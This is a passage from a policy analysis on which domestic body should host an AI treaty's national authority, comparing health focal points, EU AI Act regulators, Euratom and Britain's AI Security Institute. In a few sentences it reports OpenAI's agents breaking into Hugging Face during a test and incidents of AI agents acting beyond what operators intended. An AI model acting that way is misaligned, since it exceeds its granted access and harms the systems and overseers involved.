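For *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (2021), Packer, Halabi and colleagues invited all 196 focal points to complete an online questionnaire in October and November 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. It had 56 questions, some based on themes from earlier interviews with 25 people, and was available in six languages. The researchers received 121 replies (62%), of which 105 were complete.

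Of the countries that replied, 79% had put the focal point in the health ministry. The rest had chosen a closely related ministry, such as social affairs, or a national health or disease-control institute. These hosts seem to have supplied enough expertise, since 96% of respondents said they knew enough to discuss a notifiable event with WHO.

Other ministries caused more trouble. Only 55% of respondents thought that most or all of their colleagues in the relevant ministries and agencies knew how and when to involve the focal point. Lack of authority and political difficulties each affected timely notification for 41%. More than 35% said that officials elsewhere in government had to clear a notice before it went to WHO, while only about 10% said they could not reach the ministries and decision-makers they needed, including senior management.

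The most common worry, which 53% of respondents said affected how promptly they reported, was how WHO would use the information, for example by passing it to other countries. 45% were worried about confidentiality, 40% about damage to the country's image, and 33% about harm to tourism or trade. A health ministry can judge whether an outbreak is dangerous, but trade is another minister's responsibility, and that minister will probably want a say.

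Most respondents (69%) said their focal point usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event was notifiable, while 28% said it took 48 to 72 hours. Packer and colleagues did not report whether the slower focal points were those that needed clearance, so these figures do not show that clearance delays notices. However, they quote a committee that reviewed the regulations during the pandemic and told WHO's board in January 2021 that focal points' limited authority and status often led to delays.

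The survey has other limits. The focal points that did not reply may have had different problems from those that did. WHO commissioned the study and commented on the draft questions, and one of the researchers worked there. Although the replies were anonymous, officials may have described how their offices should have worked rather than how they did. Only 5% said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency, which most officials would be reluctant to admit.

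The survey's biggest limit as a guide to choosing a host is that most of the focal points were in similar institutions. Only about 25 of those that replied were outside a health ministry, and they were still in health or social policy. The survey therefore cannot show whether a foreign ministry would have done better. A diplomat might need fewer permissions to write to WHO, but would have to wait for doctors to explain what had happened.

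A suitable ministry does not guarantee a working office either. *Integrated disease surveillance and response in humanitarian context* reports that South Sudan's focal point, which is in the health ministry, has lacked enough staff and has had no official email address or telephone line for contacting WHO and other parts of government. The focal point still notified WHO of outbreaks of yellow fever and measles in 2019. Contact is rarely this difficult elsewhere. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) reports that an average of 99% of focal points could be reached by email in exercises that WHO ran in the Western Pacific between 2008 and 2024.

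### A second office under the amended regulations

Governments agreed on amendments to the health regulations in June 2024, and these came into force on 19 September 2025. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *Transforming the 2024 amendments to WHO’s International Health Regulations*, the amendments were meant to address several problems that focal points had raised, including weak cooperation between ministries and too little authority to report.

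The main institutional change is that each party must now have a National IHR Authority. In a letter to governments, WHO (2025) quotes the definition of this authority as an entity that the state designates or establishes "to coordinate the implementation of these Regulations within the jurisdiction of the State Party". The existing focal point continues to handle communication with WHO.

The definition does not name a ministry or give the new authority power over other ministries. If a government puts the authority in the health ministry and changes nothing else, the same officials may still have to wait for the same permissions. Under the amended text, according to a copy from the Council of the European Union, states should adjust their laws or administrative arrangements where appropriate, so the result will depend largely on what each parliament does.

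It is too early to know whether the change has worked. A repeat of the 2019 survey would help, especially if it compared countries that gave their authority legal powers with those that gave it only a title. Without waiting for that survey, the drafters of an AI treaty could require from the start that one office be able to obtain information from other ministries and send it abroad.

### Banks, outbreaks and AI developers

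Financial intelligence units in the Egmont Group received about 22.6 million reports of suspicion in 2024 from thousands of banks and other businesses, so much of their work is sorting. An AI authority would deal with only a few frontier developers, and its staff could read every declaration and telephone the person who wrote it. Expertise would therefore matter more than the capacity to process reports. Each relationship with a developer would also matter more than a financial intelligence unit's relationship with any one bank. If one bank misses a criminal's payment, another may notice the money later, but if the only frontier developer in a country hides a training run, the authority may have no other source.

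A bank reports on its customers, while an AI developer would mostly report on itself. The buffer between banks and the police protects a bank that has made an honest mistake about a customer. It would do less for a developer whose declaration might reveal its own breach. The closer parallel is a company that rents out computing power and suspects a customer of training an undeclared model. Like a bank, it could lose business by reporting, and it might prefer to tell a regulator or a technical body rather than a security agency.

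The health evidence has a different weakness, because an AI declaration could contain trade secrets. News of an outbreak can reduce a country's tourism and exports, but it does not reveal a company's methods to its competitors. An outbreak is also hard to keep secret for long, because patients go to hospital and travellers cross borders, whereas a training run inside a data centre might stay hidden indefinitely. Developers would therefore have more reason than a tourism ministry to ask for a report to be delayed or cut, and the government might be less afraid of being found out if it agreed.

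If AI declarations were annual, like chemical ones, some delay would be harmless, and other ministries would have time to read them and object. They would have much less time after a serious incident or an urgent question from an inspectorate. The implementing law could give other ministries a fixed number of hours to comment on urgent reports, after which the authority could send the report without their approval.

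## The European Union: regulators chosen under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a more direct guide than banking or disease outbreaks because it requires the 27 member countries to choose supervisors for AI itself. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Each country must name the authorities that will supervise AI products and one office to serve as the contact point for outsiders. Countries have most often chosen their telecoms regulator. The European Commission, rather than these national bodies, supervises the makers of the most capable models.

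### What Article 70 demands

Article 70 of the Act requires each country to have at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI products once they are on sale, and can demand corrections and impose fines. A notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that assess certain risky products before sale. One of the market surveillance authorities must also be the single point of contact for the Commission, other member states and the public.

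Under this last rule, the office that deals with Brussels on the AI Act must itself enforce the Act. This excludes the arrangement France uses for chemical weapons, in which the foreign ministry forwards figures that other ministries have checked.

The Act is also much more demanding than Article VII(4) of the CWC, which leaves staffing and powers to each government. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires the authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias". They need enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, computing, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights and safety risks. Each government must reassess these needs every year and report its authorities' funding and staffing to the Commission every two years.

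The article sets no minimum number of staff, so each government decides what is enough. The independence requirement is also loose. Governments can appoint any kind of public entity, as the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* explains, and Hungary appointed its Minister for Enterprise Development. Still, the drafters of an AI treaty could copy the reporting duty. An inspectorate that received staffing figures every two years would at least know which National Authorities had nobody able to check a declaration.

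### Who chose what

In spring 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight of the 27 EU countries, and three of the eight still needed final national approval. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, keeps a fuller table, last updated on 17 June. The count below groups the lead bodies in that table by type and also reflects the laws that Germany and Ireland completed in July.

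| Type of lead body | Settled in law | Proposed, announced or partly settled |
|---|---|---|
| Communications or network regulator | Cyprus, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Slovenia | Czech Republic, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| New AI body | Ireland | Poland, Spain |
| Digital agency | Denmark, Malta | Slovakia |
| Consumer protection authority | | France, Latvia |
| Data protection authority | | Luxembourg |
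| Cybersecurity agency | Italy | |
| Economic ministry | Hungary | |

Ten of the 21 countries with a known preference favour a communications or network regulator, and Austria and Belgium seem likely to join them. Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had not shown a clear preference by June.

No country chose its foreign ministry, the ministry that most often chairs national authorities for chemical weapons. The main reason is probably that the AI Act regulates products in a shared market, and foreign ministries have no experience of ordering companies to change their software. The table is therefore good evidence of which bodies governments trust to supervise AI products, but weak evidence of which they would want to speak to an international inspectorate.

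Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found 72 bodies with roles under the Act in 30 countries, including Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. About two-thirds of these countries had spread the powers across existing regulators, and about a quarter had concentrated them in one main body. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, counts every authority that checks products that might contain AI, from toys to lifts, and includes the Greek recycling agency.

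Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of networks such as telecoms and energy. Since 29 July 2026 it has been the contact point and the supervisor for AI in areas that had no regulator before. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) explains that the financial regulator and the states' media authorities keep their own sectors so that companies can keep dealing with officials they already know. A central unit helps the other authorities with difficult cases. Under this arrangement, banks deal with a regulator that already understands banking, but that regulator needs either its own AI specialists or help from the central unit.

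Ireland spread the work more widely. It gave supervision to 15 existing bodies and then created a central office, the AI Office of Ireland, to coordinate them. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026) calls this plan a distributed model. In July, Ireland's Department of Enterprise (2026) announced the office's first chief executive. The office must encourage consistent enforcement, support joint investigations and give the other bodies access to technical and legal expertise.

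The Irish parliament's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) makes the office independent in its functions "subject to this Act", but it also lets the enterprise minister give the office directions and requires the office to have regard to government policy. After consulting the office and other ministers, the minister can add functions connected with its existing ones. That could be a quick way to give the office some treaty work, though new powers over companies would surely need another Act.

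Spain created a specialist AI agency in 2023, before the AI Act was final, but did not expect it to supervise all AI. The agency has autonomy within the digital ministry. A draft law would make it responsible for most of the Act's bans, several classes of high-risk AI and the transparency rules, while other regulators would keep the rest.

Data protection authorities were another obvious choice, because they have experience investigating technology companies and defending their independence from ministers. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that many governments gave them a role, mostly as market surveillance authorities, but some left them out. Only Luxembourg proposed one as its main supervisor and contact point. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority would share the coordinating role with the inspectorate for digital infrastructure. A treaty on frontier models would need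 other skills, because a training run can exceed a limit on computing power without misusing personal data.

### Why so many governments were late

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. In June 2026, only nine had named both kinds of authority the Act requires, and six had named neither. In March, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) described limited capacity and the difficulty of getting regulators to cooperate across sectors and borders. A government that divides the work among ten or fifteen bodies has to settle who does what before it can notify the European Commission.

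Legislation also took time. The German cabinet adopted its draft law only in February 2026, six months after the deadline. Ireland named its existing regulators by ministerial regulation a few days before the deadline, and Euronews (2025) reported that the Irish government considered itself one of the few that were fully ready. But Ireland's new AI Office needed an Act of parliament, which the president signed almost a year later. A government in a hurry to join a treaty would therefore do better to name an existing body first and build a new one afterwards.

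Naming a body does not always settle who will supervise the Act. A Danish law made the Agency for Digital Government the coordinating supervisor from August 2025. A year later, when rules on chatbots and manipulated images began to apply, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not named a national supervisor. The law may have covered only the parts of the Act that already applied when it took effect.

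The Commission can start legal proceedings against a government that misses the deadline. Few international inspectorates have a power as strong, so an AI treaty that simply copied Article 70 would probably lead to even more late designations than the EU has had.

### Brussels supervises the model makers

The AI Act separates AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, from general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and on which other companies build products. Examples of these models include GPT, Gemini and those of the French developer Mistral. National authorities supervise most systems, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on models (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*), and it does so through its AI Office.

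Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties, including evaluation and risk assessment. The Act presumes that a model may belong in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. This notification is already close to a declaration under a treaty, and the company sends it to the Commission without going through a national office.

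The Commission's enforcement powers over AI models began on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

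The EU amended the Act shortly before that date, through a package called the digital omnibus. The package delayed important rules on high-risk systems, but the powers over models started on time. The original Act already made the AI Office responsible for products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a developer's own chatbot. In its omnibus proposal, the Commission also asked to supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Supervision is moving towards Brussels, at least for the companies most relevant to a treaty.

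The AI Office used its new position quickly. The Commission asked more than 30 companies for information on 1 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). But the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or roughly one for each company contacted. The unit may still have far more expertise on frontier models than most member states, since a national regulator that cannot supervise those models has little reason to hire people who understand them.

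The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release. Uuk (2026), citing press reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, writes that this made it unclear whether the Act applied when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. A treaty that limited training would almost by definition concern events before release, so the AI Office would need new powers to verify compliance.

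### Who answers when a treaty binds the state

Suppose France joined an AI treaty and the inspectorate asked how much computing power Mistral had used in a training run. The treaty would bind France, but the country's proposed contact point under the AI Act, the French consumer protection authority, would have no power over Mistral's models. The AI Office might know the answer, but it works for the Commission, which the treaty would not bind unless the EU had joined too.

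France might not be free to join alone. EU law stops members from making treaties by themselves that could affect common EU rules, such as the AI Act's rules on models. But national security remains each member's responsibility, and the Act does not cover military AI. The EU and its members would probably both have to sign a treaty that dealt with both commercial models and military uses.

Brussels could not do the work alone for other reasons too. The AI Act applies to developers that sell in Europe, so the AI Office supervises American developers that do so even if they train their models in Texas. A treaty inspectorate would normally ask the United States about a training run in Texas. The EU would have to declare activity on its own territory, including at data centres that foreign developers rent there. The AI Office's knowledge of a developer would help to interpret those declarations,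 but somebody would still have to find the data centres and get inspectors into them.

### Euratom as a precedent

Europe has had this problem before, with nuclear material. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is separate from the EU but has the same members, and the Commission runs it. Its 1957 founding treaty made the Commission responsible for checking that civil nuclear material was used only as declared. When the members without nuclear weapons joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they also had to accept safeguards from the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate.

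The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed states to make safeguards agreements "either individually or together with other States". Some governments, including the Soviet Union, had objected that relying on Euratom alone would mean Europeans inspecting themselves. The states, Euratom and the IAEA all became parties to a 1973 agreement that took effect in 1977. Nuclear operators send accounts of their nuclear material to the Commission, which checks them and reports to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors can then verify the results themselves, often on joint visits with Euratom inspectors.

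In nuclear safeguards, the Commission does much of what a National Authority does for chemical weapons, but member states keep some responsibilities. Under a protocol that has given the IAEA wider access since 2004, the Commission provides most of the information on nuclear material, while each state is responsible for matters such as certain research and the manufacture of some equipment. States can ask the Commission to take on part of that work. France, which has nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA.

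An AI treaty could use the same division. Developers would declare their models and training runs to the AI Office, which would check the figures and send them to the inspectorate. A national body would find the large data centres, arrange inspectors' entry and handle anything involving national security. The treaty would have to let the EU become a party, and the EU would have to tell the other parties which matters it handled and which its member states handled. Without such a list, the inspectorate could spend weeks being referred back and forth between the EU and a member state.

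The comparison has limits. Euratom's inspectors have a right under its treaty to enter places and see people and data, and the Commission can seek a court order if an operator refuses. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models let the Commission obtain documents and access to the model, but give it no similar right to enter a data centre. Euratom had also been inspecting for well over a decade before its agreement with the IAEA took effect, while the AI Office would have had only a short time to gain experience if an AI treaty came soon.

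Sharing the work in this way can also leave a state without skills of its own. Britain left Euratom in January 2020 but remained under its safeguards arrangements until the end of that year. By then Britain needed a national system of nuclear accounting, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation took on the work. EU members are unlikely to leave in large numbers, but they would face the same problem if the AI Office were overstretched and no national body could step in.

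### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding treaty text on AI already provides for domestic oversight. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no inspectors, and its parties report to one another at a conference.

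Article 26 requires each party to establish or designate one or more "effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance. The mechanisms must be independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources they need. A party with several such bodies must help them cooperate where practicable. The article's demands resemble those of Article 70 of the AI Act, but like the CWC, it leaves the type of body entirely to the government.

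The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU signed on behalf of its members the day the convention opened for signature. In June 2025, when no signatory had yet ratified, the Commission proposed that the EU do so.

The EU plans to apply the convention through the AI Act and its other existing laws. Oversight would therefore fall to the bodies that governments have already named and to the authorities that protect fundamental rights (CMS counts 208 of these authorities). This arrangement suits a convention about rights, because those bodies hear complaints from the people affected. It would be a poor model for a treaty with inspections, which needs a single office that can answer questions about a particular data centre.

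The EU's behaviour here suggests that next time it would probably want to sign as the EU and reuse the machinery of the AI Act. The Commission is already doing some of the diplomacy. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance.

### Is a regulator a good host?

A regulator's greatest advantage is that it can already compel companies to act. National authorities under the AI Act can demand documents and data sets, order corrections and impose penalties. They can also see a high-risk system's source code if they need it to judge compliance and other evidence has proved insufficient. A regulator would still need new legal powers for a treaty, because its existing ones concern products, but it would have lawyers and investigators who knew how to use such powers.

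Independence from ministers is another benefit. If a trade minister wanted to leave an embarrassing training run out of a declaration, a regulator with its own legal duties would be better placed to refuse. Australia achieves some of this independence inside its foreign ministry by having a statutory director. But the EU's regulators are not entirely separate from economic policy. Ireland's AI Office has a legal duty to promote AI innovation, and the head of the Bundesnetzagentur describes his agency as an "enabler". Ireland's junior minister for AI is also responsible for trade promotion, and according to the Offaly Independent's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), she said Ireland was home to many of the world's leading model providers. A government proud of hosting those companies may be reluctant to see its regulator penalise them.

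The same independence is a disadvantage abroad. A regulator can explain a mistake in a declaration to an inspectorate, but it cannot promise that the government will change the law or accept another inspection. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes the agency's role as dealing with the Commission and its counterparts in other member states. These officials all apply the same law. A dispute with China or the United States over access to a frontier developer would be much closer to ordinary diplomacy. Telecoms regulators have some practice at this, since their staff help negotiate how countries share radio frequencies, but the foreign ministry would probably have to lead.

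Lack of expertise is the more serious weakness. CMS doubts that most national authorities could interpret an AI system's source code even if they obtained it. Checking the log of a frontier training run would be at least as hard. The Commission's panel of independent scientists can advise national authorities on request. That might be enough for a member state with two or three large data centres, but in a state with several frontier developers, disputes would be frequent and the regulator would need its own experts to follow them.

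For an EU member, a regulator makes sense as the domestic half of a split model, in which the AI Office checks the developers' figures and diplomats handle disputes between governments. A country outside the EU has no AI Office, so if it gave the job to its telecoms regulator, it would have to find technical staff elsewhere in government or compete with developers to hire them.

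## Britain's AI Security Institute: technical skill without legal powers

Britain is outside the EU and cannot draw on the Commission's AI Office, but its AI Security Institute already employs the kind of technical staff that most European regulators lack. The institute is a government research body that tests the most advanced models, often before their release. It has no power to make developers hand over models or answer questions. A treaty office would need both technical staff and these powers, so Britain would have to decide whether to give the powers to the institute or to another body.

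### What the institute is

The government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyber-attacks, leaving aside bias and free speech. That narrower task would suit a treaty on advanced AI, which would also be about dangerous capabilities rather than problems such as biased hiring software.

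The institute has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracted skilled people despite paying less than companies do. Testers in several other countries use Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software.

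The institute's home department is less clear. The directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on the institute's website on 30 November, when the site still placed the institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the minister for AI now works in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so the website is probably out of date.

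Britain's chemical weapons office survived its moves between ministries partly because its powers came from an Act of Parliament. The AI Security Institute has no Act of its own, so a new minister could change its task or merge it with another body without asking Parliament.

### What it takes to test a model

In May 2026 the institute published a measurement of how good AI models had become at hacking. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that, by this measure, the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is more than a fivefold increase each year, and most recent models were well above the trend.

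A ministry could do very little of the work behind such a figure. Testers usually begin by collecting hacking tasks of varying difficulty and estimating how long each would take a skilled person. They then need access to the model and to software tools that let it act on a computer, since without the right tools it will fail at tasks it could otherwise do. They run the model in an isolated environment, many times on each task because one success may be luck. They use the success rates to work out the longest task it can complete reliably, then repeat the process with newer models to get a trend.

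The hardest part of testing a model is often interpreting a failure, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have set up the test badly. An official without technical training could read the final graph, but if the developer's own tests gave a lower figure, the official would have to take the developer's word for it. The institute could run its own tests and say which figure it believed.

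The institute's model testing would be very useful if a treaty set limits on what models can do. It would help less with a limit on the computing power used in training, because testing a finished model does not reveal how much its developer used. The institute's engineers would probably understand a training log better than any other British officials, but checking logs is a different job from the one they do now. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest verification as a possible research programme for the institute and ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research.

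### What it lacks for treaty work

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, calls the institute's work invaluable but points out that it "is not a regulator". The report lists ten gaps in how Britain governs AI. Four of them would be especially serious for a treaty office:

| Gap identified by the committee | What it would mean under a treaty |
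|---|---|
| No statutory power of access to models | The office could not test a model to check a declaration if the developer refused |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Britain could not pass on an incident that a developer had kept to itself |
| Insufficient controls on training and on use inside the company | The office could not intervene in a training run before release |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The office could not act on an inspectorate's finding |

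The institute could not get international inspectors into a data centre, or fine a company that kept them out. The British chemical office, by contrast, works under an Act with criminal penalties for firms that do not report.

The institute also cannot speak for the country. When Lord Goldsmith asked in September what Britain was discussing with other governments about superintelligent AI, the question went to the Foreign Office. The answer, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), says the institute shares information on models with its counterparts abroad. It adds that Britain chairs an international network for AI measurement and evaluation whose members include the United States, the EU and France. These contacts would help in a technical dispute with an inspectorate, but a minister would still have to decide whether to accept another inspection or admit a breach.

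British law could not supply everything the institute lacks. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A treaty would partly solve this by making each state responsible for activity on its own territory. Britain would be responsible for its data centres and for developers working in the country, such as London-based Google DeepMind. The institute's good relations with American developers would therefore matter less for Britain's own declarations than they do for the institute's testing today.

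### Agreement first, legislation later

On 30 November, MPs asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whether he would introduce an AI bill, and he indicated that common international principles should come first. The government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government hopes to reach agreement in the G20 through the proposed Manchester Compact, using the institute's technical standards as a basis for discussion, while Burnham's Cabinet committee oversees AI at home.

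Ministers have not ruled out a law. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

In the same speech, Narayan described the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833 with four inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Narayan used this example to argue that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The AI Security Institute has the opposite problem from those early laws, since it has over a hundred experts but no laws to enforce.

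For now, the government wants existing regulators to oversee most AI at the point of use. A financial regulator, for example, would supervise a bank's AI. This does not help much with a treaty that limits training, which happens before anybody uses the model.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to a suitable law. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would bring data centres under security rules and require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A treaty office could build on that legal relationship with data centres, but the bill covers attacks on computers rather than what their owners use them for. Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully deal with AI.

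Parliament had been asking for more since the summer. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wanted a comprehensive AI law and a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

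The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November and, according to Business Quarter, emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. If that is its settled view, the committee's main request remains unmet, because none of those regulators covers the whole chain from training to use.

In its report, the business committee recommends targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety. The committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could help to secure such a convention in 2027.

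There is some sense in waiting for an agreement, because Britain does not know what a treaty would require companies to declare, and a law passed now might not match it. But almost any treaty with inspections would require powers to demand records, enter sites and protect trade secrets. Parliament could pass those first and let ministers set the thresholds later by regulation. Otherwise Britain could be bound by a treaty it had no legal means to carry out, as the United States was in 1997.

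### Would developers share less with an enforcer?

The main argument against making the institute the National Authority is that developers share information with a research partner that they would withhold from an enforcer. A company that lets the institute test an unreleased model gets free advice on the model's weaknesses without risking a fine. If the testers could penalise the company, its lawyers would want to check every answer before its engineers gave it.

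The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Leading developers have let the institute test unreleased models although no law required it, so cooperation can work without legal powers. It might also continue if the institute acquired them.

Burnham told MPs that some people in the industry are worried by the pace of development and think governments need to intervene, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of part of the session. But a company that wants rules for the whole industry may still be guarded with the official who enforces them.

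Byrne pointed out in the same session that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report about its use of AI. Anthropic was evidently willing to show the evaluator, in confidence, material that it would not publish, which supports the case for a trusted research partner. However, a law can also protect confidential information, as Australia's does for chemical plants.

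The institute's directors have been blunt in public without asking for it to become a regulator, at least in the passages of their letter that Burnham read out. They warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also described current safety methods as having "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported. The institute depends on developers' goodwill but was still willing to publish an unwelcome assessment of their technology. However, the letter assessed the industry as a whole, and the institute would find it harder to criticise one company whose next model it hoped to test.

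Experience in other fields suggests that legal powers and goodwill produce different kinds of information. Few chemical firms replied to governments that did not threaten penalties, whereas banks may withhold mere suspicions from a police unit. Penalties are better at getting a company to state facts it has on file than at getting an engineer to mention a worry that nobody asked about.

How much the argument matters therefore depends on what the treaty limits. If it limited computing power, the authority would mainly need facts that the law could require developers to report, such as where they trained a model and how many chips they used. If it limited dangerous capabilities, the authority would rely much more on developers' candour, because their engineers know better than any visitor where a model is likely to misbehave.

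The European Union may provide better evidence on whether to keep research and enforcement apart. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine many of the developers that cooperate voluntarily with the institute. If those developers gave the Commission only what the law required but continued to show the institute their unreleased models, the case for separation would be much stronger.

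### Seventeen days in autumn

Voluntary access can also stop. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. An American official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It said in its announcement that it was working with the American government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three models that the two companies launched on 22 September. It is unclear whether OpenAI complied.

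The White House then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption itself may have been longer.

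The episode shows how fragile the institute's access is, but it is weaker evidence for giving the institute statutory powers. The developers stopped cooperating because the US government asked them to wait, not because they distrusted the institute. If a British law had required them to hand over the models, they would have faced conflicting demands from the two governments and would probably have put Washington first. A treaty would have helped more, because the United States itself would have promised to allow verification.

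A refusal by the company would be a bigger problem for a National Authority. If the inspectorate suspected that a developer in Britain had exceeded a limit on training, the developer might face a fine or have to abandon an expensive model, and its lawyers might well advise it to stop talking to the institute. A voluntary arrangement would allow it to do so. The authority could only tell the inspectorate that it had asked and the company had declined, and Britain would then be responsible for the failure to answer.

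The United States moved towards compulsory reporting two days before news of the reversal, when President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. American officials may therefore learn of an incident that the institute hears about only if the developer chooses to report it.

### A statute for the institute, or an adviser's role

Parliament could turn the institute into the National Authority by statute. The director could hold a post created by law, as in Australia, with powers to demand declarations, send staff into data centres and impose penalties. The people who spotted a problem in a declaration could then act on it themselves, without persuading another agency that it was serious.

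The institute would need lawyers, investigators and people experienced in handling declarations. It might also have to take engineers away from testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, discussing other new tasks rather than a treaty, warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset.

The institute's existing work could also make it a less impartial enforcer. Burnham has offered developers its help with independent evaluation of their models, so in a later dispute it might be judging its own work, as a Commerce Department would be if it had approved a model's release. He has also suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. If they came from the institute, they would have to help the companies while being prepared to testify against them.

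The institute also runs powerful models itself, which would make its role as the National Authority more awkward. Narayan's September statement lists it, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as having reported incidents in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. The institute would therefore be collecting reports of such incidents from developers while having some of its own to report.

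Alternatively, the institute could advise an authority based elsewhere, such as in the business department. Britain already has this arrangement for chemical weapons, with Porton Down as the adviser. Porton Down is itself open to inspection, so it helps that a separate office answers for its compliance. For AI, the authority would hold the powers and sign the declarations, while the institute's engineers would check the figures and join the host team.

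The two bodies would then have to agree on what the institute could share. Developers would treat the institute as an enforcer if it told the authority everything, but the authority would gain little from its advice if it told the authority nothing. A law could forbid the authority to penalise a developer on the basis of material volunteered for research, except where there was an immediate danger, but let it demand the same records under its own powers. This might not reassure developers much, since officials who knew what the volunteered material contained would know which records to demand. Using different staff for research and treaty work would help, if the institute had enough of them.

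The authority would also need rules on outside jobs. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford was keeping his post as chair of ARIA while taking a senior lobbying role at Anthropic. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. The same worry would apply to anyone who checked several developers' declarations and then went to work for one of them.

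The institute looks better suited to an adviser's role if the treaty mainly limits computing power, because the authority could demand most of what it needed and the institute could keep its research relationships. Parliament could also give the authority a legal right to have the institute test a model when a declaration looked doubtful. That would fill the gap in access that the business committee identified, without making the testers responsible for penalties. The authority would still need a few engineers of its own to recognise when the institute's advice was wrong.

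If the treaty mainly limited capabilities, however, nearly all the difficult work would be testing. A separate authority might then do little more than sign the institute's conclusions, and giving the institute legal powers by statute would be simpler.

Britain would need an Act of Parliament for either arrangement. If it waited for the G20 summit in November 2027 and then took about three years to pass the law, as it did for chemical weapons, the Act would not be ready until about the end of 2030.

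## Italy: a cybersecurity agency as AI supervisor

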